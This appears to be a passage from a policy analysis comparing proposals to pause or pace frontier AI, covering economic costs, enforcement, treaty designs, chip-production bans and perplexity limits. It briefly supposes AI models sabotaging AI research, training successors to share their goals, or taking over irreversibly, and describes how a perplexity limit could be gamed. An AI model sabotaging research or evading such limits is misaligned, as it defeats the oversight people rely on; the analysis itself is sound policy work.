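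The powers extended the break in construction in 1930, and it held for about 14 years in all. By then Japanese nationalists saw the ratio as a humiliation. Leaving the treaty required two years' notice, which Japan gave in December 1934. This gave the other navies warning of the coming race, but it also gave Japan time to design the largest battleships ever built.

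## What would a pause cost, and who would bear the cost?

Krueger writes that the world could stop AI development without "tanking the U.S. economy". This is plausible if inference-only chips are permitted, as Eichengreen and colleagues propose, because businesses could keep the AI services they already use and extend them to new customers. A halt without replacement chips would cost far more. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, which favors ending production of chips for training clusters, puts the cost in the trillions of dollars. Ending production would also disrupt weather modeling and medical imaging, which use the same chips.

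The most immediate loss would be investment. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $700 billion in 2026, most of it for AI. The four spent roughly $400 billion in 2025. The increase equals almost 1 percent of US GDP, but the part spent on chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea adds to output there instead. If half the increase stays in the United States, it adds about half a percentage point to American growth, which is a fifth of the total if the economy grows by 2.5 percent.

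If a pause then halved this spending within a year, the direct loss would be a little over 0.5 percent of GDP on the same assumption. The US economy shrank by about 4 percent in the recession of 2007–09, so lost construction alone would not crash the economy. Falling share prices and unpaid loans could make the damage much worse. Cheaper credit would offset some of the damage. In *After the AI Bubble Bursts*, Eichengreen (2026) calls data-center investment a major contributor to the rise in US interest rates, so other borrowers would benefit if that investment fell.

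### Chipmakers and their suppliers

Nvidia had revenue of about $216 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, around 90% of it from data centers. A hard pause would end production of its main products. The company could design inference-only chips instead, but a new AI chip usually takes two or three years to reach volume production.

If governments banned the old chips immediately, Nvidia could lose almost $200 billion in sales in each of the two years before the new chips were ready, and its suppliers would have idle packaging lines and few orders for memory. If governments waited for the new chips, Nvidia would add about 12 million training chips to the 20 million that already exist, even if its output stayed at the level expected for 2026. Waiting would cost less but make the pause less secure, because governments would begin it with a much larger stock to guard, even if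 they sent the extra chips straight to monitored data centers.

Once inference-only chips were available, replacing the old ones would bring chipmakers several years of orders, though perhaps at lower prices. Yuan and Long (2026) point out in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that ordinary AI chips do arithmetic very fast but have too little memory for a modern model. While a model writes an answer, the chip's arithmetic units run at less than 10 percent of capacity, and a buyer who needs more memory has to pay for more arithmetic too. Inference-only chips could leave out much of this idle capacity. Memory makers such as SK Hynix would do well if the new chips kept the model's weights in high-bandwidth memory, but badly if manufacturers wired the weights into the circuits.

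After AI executives called for slower development in September, market watchers expected shares in chipmakers and their suppliers to fall at first but probably recover, because demand for chips and energy exceeded supply, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026). But the executives were not proposing to stop Nvidia from making its chips, and a production ban would give shareholders less reason to expect a quick recovery.

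### Data centers and AI developers

A pause would leave cloud companies with unfinished data centers, some of them planned for training. The buildings, power connections and cooling would work for inference too, but much of the expensive network that joins tens of thousands of chips would be wasted. The number of sites that still found tenants would depend on demand for inference. Deloitte reports that many people expect AI computing to shift from training toward inference in 2026, but it does not share the view that this could mean fewer data centers and less spending. Owners of existing chips might be able to charge more for a while, since new ones would be scarce.

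AI developers would save the cost of training. *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how developers have to fund successive research cycles while securing enough infrastructure for rapidly growing demand. A coordinated slowdown could ease this financial pressure, though Hsiao finds no public evidence that this motivated the September appeals.

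Their shareholders could still lose heavily, because they have paid for models that don't exist yet. A standard formula for the value of a company whose profits grow steadily is:

value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose a developer will earn $10 billion next year and investors require a return of 10 percent. If they expect profits to grow 8 percent a year, the company is worth $500 billion. If a pause cuts expected growth to 3 percent, it is worth $143 billion. Even if the money saved on training raised profit to $15 billion, the company would be worth only $214 billion.

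A global pause would hurt a developer less than pausing alone. OpenAI said on 30 November that halting the training and evaluation of its strongest model in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). If every rival stopped too, most of that disadvantage would disappear. But if the rules let trailing developers catch up, the leaders would have to compete on price, which would benefit their customers.

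### How losses could reach pension funds, insurers and banks

Eichengreen's article on AI debt appeared on 16 October, a day after *Vanguardia* ran the op-ed. He writes about a market slump, not a pause, which might begin if businesses find AI less useful than they had hoped or switch to small open-weight models on their own computers. A pause would hurt data-center owners for a different reason, but they would owe the same debts to the same lenders.

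Eichengreen worries more about these debts than about shares. A sharp fall in technology shares would reduce consumption and investment, but there is little evidence that banks and insurers are heavily exposed to it. Data center sponsors, however, don't have enough spare cash to cover the full cost of construction, and much of the difference comes from private credit funds, nonbank firms that negotiate loans privately.

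Suppose a company borrows $7 billion toward a $10 billion data center, at 8 percent interest over ten years. It owes about $1.04 billion a year. If tenants pay $1.8 billion a year and running the site costs $0.4 billion, the company has $1.4 billion left for debt payments. A 20 percent fall in rent would use up the margin, and a larger fall would lead to default unless the company had other money.

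Pension funds, insurance companies and university endowments supply most of the money in private credit, so people saving for retirement could bear the loss. Some credit funds have bought insurers and can fill the insurers' portfolios with loans. If such an insurer got into trouble, its owner could put in more capital, or healthy insurers could pay for a rescue through state guarantee funds. If the whole industry were in trouble, the federal government might have to rescue it, as it did American International Group in 2008.

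Banks can lose money on data centers they didn't finance directly, because they lend to private credit firms and take the firms' loans as collateral. The firms also bundle loans and sell bonds that pay out as borrowers repay. These bonds come in tranches, which take losses in a fixed order, starting from the bottom. Suppose a $1 billion bundle has a bottom tranche of $100 million, a middle one of $200 million and a top one of $700 million. Losses of $150 million would wipe out the bottom tranche and a quarter of the middle one, but leave the top one intact. Eichengreen warns that too little is known about how risky the middle tranches are and who holds them.

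A hard pause might do less damage than such a slump, since data centers could still sell AI services to customers who want them. But it could be more sudden, because a single decision would affect every training site at once. Governments could phase it in, although a long notice period would encourage stockpiling. They could also buy the old chips, some of which serve as collateral for loans. Buying all the old chips would cost about $500 billion at the price assumed earlier, less than the four cloud companies are investing in 2026.

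### Workers and users

Researchers who train models would not necessarily lose their jobs. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a company pausing alone could move staff to alignment and product work. Anthropic has done this on a small scale. Yicai reports that the company postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks, to January at the earliest, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Construction workers and chip-factory technicians would be more vulnerable, because their work depends on new orders. People whose jobs a better model could do would have longer to adapt, though employers could keep automating with approved models.

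Most users would notice only that the AI models had stopped improving. Scientists couldn't run conventional climate simulations on chips that run only approved AI models, so they would need access to existing chips under inspection, or an exemption for new ones.

### How much value is left in existing models?

The largest economic cost may be lost growth. Yicai reported in September that the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion thought AI could raise productivity growth by 1.08 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would make an economy about 11 percent larger than it would otherwise be.

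If half of this gain required new frontier models, a ten-year pause would cost a $32 trillion economy, roughly the size of the US economy, about $10 trillion in total. If only a tenth of the gain required them, the cost would be about $2 trillion. Either figure is far larger than the direct loss of construction. A pause could cost trillions without causing a recession, so showing that it wouldn't "tank" the economy doesn't show that it would be cheap.

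There is good evidence that companies can get much more out of the models they have. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that those given an assistant built on a version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. Most companies have yet to reorganize their work around far better models, and history suggests that this can take decades. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, almost 20 years after the first power stations opened. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories.

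Medicine may be especially neglected. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told the DealBook Summit in November that frontier laboratories earn their money from coding, so all except Google assign few staff to healthcare. He said some have at most one person working on it (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

But using old models better can't always make up for the lack of new ones. If a pause had begun in March 2024, when models could handle only tasks of about four minutes, no company could have handed them a day's programming, however it reorganized its work. A pause that began now could prevent an improvement as large as the one since then, and nobody could measure what the models that were never trained would have done.

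### Delayed medicine and science

Lifland quotes Amodei's essay, which called a pause undesirable partly because "there are great benefits to AI". Delaying those benefits could lead to many deaths. If new models would bring forward by five years a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, a pause that prevented this would result in 500,000 more deaths.

A pause would delay some treatments less than others. Clinical trials take years, so a drug discovered with a new model in 2028 might not reach patients until the late 2030s even without a pause. Hendrycks would exempt narrow models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A hard pause could allow them even after production of training chips had ended, because they can be small. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 processor cores in about 11 days. An exemption would not help with discoveries that needed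 a more capable general model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives a more basic reply. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, arguing that people can benefit from AI's growth only if they avoid its risks. Whether this justifies a pause depends on the size of both the risk and the delay. Suppose a pause costs a fraction c of the total future benefits and lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would destroy all of them from p to q. It is worthwhile if:

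(1 − q)(1 − c) > 1 − p

| Risk without a pause (p) | Risk must fall below this if the pause costs 1% | Risk must fall below this if the pause costs 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | No reduction is enough |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 15.8% |

Two people can therefore agree about every cost in this calculation and still disagree about a pause if one puts the risk at 2 percent and the other at 20 percent. The timescale matters too, because ten lost years are a small part of the future if humanity survives for centuries, but a large part of the life of a patient who is ill now.

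Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, weighs these considerations in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith accepts that delaying safe superintelligence would cost people alive today and could leave civilization less secure against other dangers. He still finds a strong case for restraint in an ideal form, and especially for building the option to stop if evidence shows that safety requires it. He also argues that anyone who admits humanity might realistically need to slow down to survive, but rejects slowing down in every case, has in effect accepted extinction in that scenario. This is a good argument for being able to pause, but it doesn't establish that a pause is warranted now.

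### Defending against attacks with existing models

A pause would also stop progress on the models that defenders use. Krueger describes a growing cybersecurity crisis, which experts warn a similar crisis in biosecurity could follow, and sees this as a reason to act against AI companies. The same crisis could also be a reason to give defenders better models soon. At the DealBook panel, Clem Delangue of Hugging Face explained how the company had used AI to fight back.

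If everyone kept to the pause, attackers would get no better models either, and defenders would have time to fix the weaknesses that today's models can exploit. Hendrycks wants labs to spend the pause closing jailbreaks and backdoors and helping to patch critical infrastructure. That is a lot of work, since Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems alone, according to Yicai.

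This reply works better for software than for biology. A company can patch a server in hours, but doctors can't protect a population from a new virus that quickly, and a better model might shorten the search for a vaccine. The reply is also weak if a government secretly trains a stronger model, since its targets would still be using older ones.

### Who would gain power?

Carlsmith's central worry is that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power and centralize AI development. Carlsmith distinguishes halting progress ("red-lighting") from approving further steps once they are safe ("green-lighting"). A green-lighting body would have to evaluate advanced models, which Carlsmith expects to be difficult unless member countries share algorithms and other secrets. Sharing these would push them toward developing AI together in one place, under whoever controlled it.

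A hard pause could begin with red-lighting alone, but its rules would also give some companies and officials more power. Companies with models on the approved list would face no new frontier competitors for ten years, and officials who controlled the list or the chip supply could favor their friends. Approving open-weight models would help, because any company could then sell access to them. Governments could also fix the list in advance and let courts review decisions about chips.

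Supporters can reasonably answer that an unrestrained race concentrates power too, perhaps in a single company or government that reaches superintelligence first, but the power held by a pause's enforcers would still be a risk. Carlsmith also worries about giving up ground to authoritarian regimes. A pause would reduce that danger if it bound China as tightly as the United States, and increase it if only democracies complied. Poorly designed restraint could also provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer.

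### Would enforcement require a surveillance state?

At the DealBook panel, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He said he used to favor narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, so a "more blunt intervention" was now necessary. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink who now runs Science Corporation, replied that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin.

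Fears of intrusive surveillance seem exaggerated for the start of a hard pause. Inspectors would watch chip factories and large data centers, which belong mostly to a small number of companies, and would not need to search private homes. Checking what existing chips compute is more intrusive because the logs contain users' conversations, but inspectors could limit the intrusion by using automated checks or switching off the chips they couldn't verify.

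Hodak's objection becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts. The trillion-weight model described earlier took 50,000 chips four weeks to train. If training efficiency grew by 50 percent a year, the same result would take about 870 chips after ten years, which would still fill a large room. If efficiency tripled every year, it would take a single chip. To prevent training on that scale, governments would have to monitor small offices and perhaps homes, or restrict research years earlier by reading scientists' code and reviewing their papers. Hendrycks's version, which covers only the biggest training runs, would avoid most of this intrusion, but it would stop fewer dangerous models as methods improved. A government that wanted to protect both privacy and safety might have to accept a pause much shorter than ten years.

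## How does the hard pause differ from other plans to slow AI?

A hard pause would restrict what chip factories make. Most other plans would let the factories carry on and restrict AI developers instead, for instance by limiting how large a model they may train or how soon they may use it in their own research.

The most similar plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted in November 2025. The AI Futures Project has published an international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. A week after the July letter, Lifland and colleagues added options for the United States alone. Amodei wants companies and democratic governments to slow development without stopping it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a common limit on how well new models predict text.

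| Plan | What it restricts | Who must agree | Means of checking | How long it lasts | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pause | Production of training chips | The chipmaking countries, including the US and China | Inspectors in chip factories | Ten years or more, if governments implement it well | Making chips that run approved models |
| Draft treaty | Large training runs and some AI research | The US and China first, then nearly everyone | Chip tracking, monitoring of chip use, interviews | Until developers can build superintelligence safely, perhaps decades | Small training runs and today's models |
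| Plan A | Frontier AI research | The US and China | International measures against cheating | A couple of years | Wide use of today's models |
| Options for the US | Computing for AI research, the models that assist it, or total risk | The US government | Auditors inside companies | Adjustable | AI services and safety research |
| Amodei's plan | Unsafe models, and early use of new models in AI research | The US government, with talks with China alongside | Mandatory tests and embedded evaluators | Open-ended, with a wait of 60 to 90 days for each model | Most training |
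| Pachocki's limit | How well new models predict text | The leading AI developers | A common measurement | Until developers can understand and monitor AI well enough | Training up to the limit, and further training of finished models |

### A treaty on training and research

The draft treaty sets two limits on training compute. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone could do smaller runs freely. A server with eight H100s working at a third of full speed would reach the lower limit in about six weeks and the upper one in about 12 years. A university could still train small models on its own server, but the trillion-weight run from the earlier examples would use 120 times the upper limit.

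Scher and colleagues set that limit low on purpose because, they write, nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and a limit set too high would do enormous harm. Their rule would have banned training two near-frontier models of 2025, DeepSeek's R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). But if training efficiency tripled every year, a run at the upper limit would match R1 after about 15 months. This is one reason the draft also restricts research on algorithms.

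The United States and China would start as the only members of an executive council that could change the limits. With two members, the council could act quickly. It could also add other countries with particular leverage over AI, perhaps including those that supply the chip industry. The United States and China would each keep their own means of checking on the other.

Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that a developer elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China paused. Under their plan, members would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and pressure holdouts with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members would disrupt a project to build superintelligence. A hard pause depends less on persuading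 outsiders, because hardly any of them can make AI chips.

The treaty and the hard pause differ most in how they treat new chips. Under the treaty, factories could keep making chips that can train models, while inspectors tracked the chips and monitored their use. If Nvidia's output stayed at the 5.9 million chips a year expected for 2026, ten years of production would raise the world's stock from 20 million to almost 80 million. A government that expelled the inspectors in the tenth year would have about four times as many chips to train on as it would under a hard pause, and many would be newer and faster.

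The treaty would restrict training from the day it took effect, because its limits would also apply to chips that companies already own. It would also let climate scientists and others who need general-purpose chips keep buying them.

Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. They also admit that it would require the United States to give up its lead, could expose secrets to inspectors, and would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They still consider the treaty preferable to a race, whereas Eichengreen and colleagues leave that judgment to policymakers.

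### Plan A and the case for a short pause

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China cooperate to pause frontier research for a couple of years while the industry builds what it needs to develop AI safely. Semafor's columnist was struck by how much economic growth the plan still forecasts, and thinks today's models could drive years of growth if there are enough data centers.

A two-year pause is much easier to protect than a ten-year one. If training efficiency triples every year and a violator's hardware stays constant, the duration formula from earlier gives a required margin in effective compute of 9-fold for two years and 59,000-fold for ten. Governments could therefore miss many hidden chips and still maintain a two-year pause.

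Banning the production of training chips would hardly be worth the trouble for a pause that short. A new AI chip takes two or three years to reach volume production, so the pause might end before the first inference-only chips arrived. The hard pause makes sense mainly to people who think safety work will take much longer than two years, or who doubt that governments would agree to a second pause if the first proved too short.

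The columnist also wrote that the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. A shorter pause requires less of them, but the same two governments would still have to agree to it.

### What the United States could do alone

Plan A puts international cooperation before serious domestic regulation. Lifland and colleagues think the reverse order may be better, and say the US government could begin today with almost no preparation. They propose four options, generally in order of difficulty.

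The simplest alternative is a temporary pause. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. The law would then limit existing chips to inference, so no one would have to build new inference chips. Companies could still generate training data to prepare for the end of the pause, and engineers could still make inference more efficient.

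Under the second option, companies would spend at least 70 percent of their computing on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving 5 percent for improving their models. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish the code and results of everything in the 25 percent. A company that used this share to improve its models would be funding work that its competitors could use for free. The safety research share could start at about 5 percent and rise once the arrangement worked. A company might also try to get around the rule by having a customer generate training data and then buying it, so companies would have to agree not to buy such data.

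As a third option, instead of the second, the government could allow only older models to assist with AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them in their own research. It would also take longer for a model to be in a position to sabotage that research or train a successor to share its goals.

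The last option is to limit the risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. In an example that Lifland and colleagues give, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that AI takes over irreversibly. They suppose that this system could lower the chance to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China, which would mean allowing each of three leading companies a risk of about 1 percent a month. The risks add up quickly. After 17 months, the combined probability would be:

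1 − 0.99³ˣ¹⁷ ≈ 40 percent

Lifland and colleagues call such a threshold "enormously high", but doubt that companies could easily meet even that. They still prefer a risk limit in principle, because it would reward a company for choosing a safer method, while a limit on computing rewards only slowness. But a risk limit depends on judgment, so companies would lobby the assessors, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A rule about computing shares or a ban on training chips would apply to every frontier company equally.

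### Amodei's plan for pacing

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) developed September's three-step plan into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators embedded in the companies. It would also set a speed limit on self-improvement and pace the frontier.

The speed limit is the most specific of these proposals. Laboratories have long used AI models for small parts of their work, such as writing code to filter data, but Amodei wants to stop companies well before full recursive self-improvement, in which no human would understand the process. If a model were significantly more capable than earlier ones, everyone would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait. The government could also block the training or release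 of models that posed an unacceptable risk.

Lifland estimates that if the waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges. They are plausible because a waiting period postpones the help that researchers get from each new model without reducing the number of chips or people working on the next one.

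Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day waiting period. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company keeps to it throughout. Anthropic has also decided to postpone its next large training run by at least six weeks, but in Lifland's model this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Yicai reports that Anthropic will extend the postponement if it has not met its safety standards by January.

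These measures are far milder than a hard pause, but a single company could start some of them immediately. They would also slow the use of AI in research, which a ban on making training chips would not affect.

### Has Amodei changed his mind about a pause?

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress, but not a stop. On 30 November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

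Six days later, he wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause alone. But he added that if a pause were global and verifiable and included China, "then yes, we should do it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He called the chances of such a pause "very low", especially the chances of it lasting long.

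Amodei's view of whether a pause was feasible hardly changed between the two statements, but he moved from rejecting any pause to supporting one on a condition. That condition addresses the first of his November reasons, since China could not build advanced AI first if the pause bound it too. His other two reasons still apply. A global pause would delay the benefits of AI just as much as an American one, and if developers can build AI safely anyway, there is less need for any pause. Amodei may have been thinking only of an American pause in November, or he may have decided that a joint one would reduce the risk enough to justify the delay.

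He also described a global slowdown that he considers more realistic. Democracies would regulate their laboratories strictly. Export controls, tighter laboratory security and a crackdown on distillation would slow China enough to let democracies do this. The Chinese government might slow its own industry a little because AI threatens its political control, and the two sides would negotiate a few matters, such as hotlines for incidents and a ban on the most horrific military uses. The White House had already agreed to an incident hotline with China in September, a step Amodei welcomed.

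This slowdown is easier to start than a hard pause because China would not have to agree to most of the measures that hold it back. But the slowdown is also less stable, because China would keep trying to get around the export controls and build its own chip industry. Under a hard pause, American and Chinese chipmakers would accept the same restriction, and inspectors could check both.

### Should one side pause first?

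Lifland replied to the November essay the next day, before Amodei's remarks about a joint pause. Amodei had written that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland read this as implying that an American slowdown might be enough, and objected that the necessary slowdown would last much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause first and then negotiate an agreement such as Plan A or the draft treaty.

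American companies would end their pause if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while their government tried to slow China down. After 6 December, Lifland and Amodei agreed that a joint pause would be worth having, but they still disagreed about whether the United States should stop before China had promised anything.

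A single company could also pause first. It could move its staff to safety and product work and keep earning money from its existing models. But a less careful rival might take the lead, depending on how far ahead the company was and how long it paused.

A conditional pause reduces that danger. If the US lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, the government could stop training for three months, see how China responded, and resume with part of the lead intact. But the pause would show good faith only if it was real, and China could doubt that it was unless the United States let outsiders check.

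Such a first step would work much better with a ban on training than with a ban on chip production. After a three-month ban on training, laboratories would still have all their chips and could start again within days. A three-month halt in production would mean about 1.5 million fewer chips at Nvidia's expected rate for 2026, and the factories would need about another three months to deliver new ones. Huawei would keep making chips in the meantime. A hard pause is therefore a poor way to open negotiations, but it could be a good way to make an agreement last once both countries had joined.

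### Limiting how well models predict text

On 30 November, OpenAI also proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Yicai reports that the limits would change as safety methods improved, and that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards each time AI crossed a new threshold. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that left humans without control of their future.

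Pachocki suggested perplexity as one basis for such limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual words of a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity on that sentence is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model gives the actual words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. Developers would agree not to let their models' perplexity fall below a certain level until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

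Researchers cannot get around a perplexity limit by finding a more efficient training method, as they could with a limit on training compute. A better method produces a more capable model within the same compute limit, but it only lets a developer reach the perplexity limit with less compute. The perplexity limit would therefore not have to be tightened every year.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but think other forms of pacing are better. One of their objections is that developers could manipulate the measure. For example, a model could give every word containing a Z a probability of zero and still be extremely capable. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would pass any perplexity test. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

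Even honest developers could have trouble comparing models, because they divide text into tokens differently. If the three-word sentence above were split into six tokens with the same total probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be the sixth root of 64, which is 2. The figure would halve even though the model predicted the sentence no better. Testers could avoid this by measuring perplexity per letter on a shared set of texts, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create fairly easily.

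A bigger gap is that a perplexity limit would cover only pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from text. Developers could still improve pre-trained models through reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think existing ones may already be good enough for this to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter models despite the limit. Pachocki acknowledges this gap too. The limit would also be hard to choose, because perplexity doesn't directly measure what a model can do, and nobody knows how low it can go.

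Like a hard pause, the limit would let unused efficiency gains build up, allowing faster progress once it was lifted. Rivals could also steal those gains while the limit was in force. Larsen and colleagues respond that the delay is still worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained. They would also limit research into more efficient pre-training.

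Unlike a hard pause, a perplexity limit requires somebody to test each model. It could work between companies that admit auditors, but inspectors can't measure the perplexity of a model they don't know exists. Rival governments that agreed to such a limit would therefore need to track chips as well.

### What acting on production gains and gives up

Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to put it into practice. Each of the plans above depends on a judgment that people can dispute: how risky a model is, whether an experiment counts as safety research, or how much more capable one model is than the last. A hard pause also involves disputes, mainly over which chip designs make training impractical. But once engineers have settled these, inspectors only have to check whether a factory is making an approved design.

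A hard pause would also be harder to abandon. A new president could cancel a rule about computing shares in a day, and companies would already have all the chips they needed. After several years of a hard pause, they would have to wait for factories to make new training chips, which would give other countries some warning. This only works if governments also deal with the old chips.

A ban on chip production alone would be slow to take effect because laboratories could still train on 20 million existing chips. A requirement that they use all their computing for outside customers could stop training within days, and a waiting period could apply to the next model a company finished. If the danger is a year or two away, a plan that restricts only future chips would take effect too late.

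A hard pause is also less flexible. The executive council in the draft treaty could raise its limit for a promising safety experiment, and a risk limit would let a developer proceed as soon as it had good evidence of safety. A hard pause treats careful and reckless developers alike. If researchers solved the alignment problem in the third year of a hard pause, the only chips suitable for using the solution in new frontier models would be any old ones that governments had kept.

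Governments could avoid much of this by using the plans in sequence. They could first stop or slow training on existing chips and register those chips while engineers designed replacements, then switch the factories to the replacements once they were ready. The first steps would be easy to reverse if the danger proved smaller than expected, and governments would have two or three years to decide whether to make the more permanent change to the factories. Lifland and colleagues also want a sequence, with domestic pacing becoming international as early as possible.

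### Responses to the October report

No government, laboratory or independent expert appears to have published a direct response to the October report by early December. Krueger's November article argued for the same kind of plan and may describe the same research, so it isn't an outside assessment. Amodei's doubt that a global pause would last comes closest to a rebuttal, but none of the three reasons he gave in November concerns chip production, which is the basis of the team's case.
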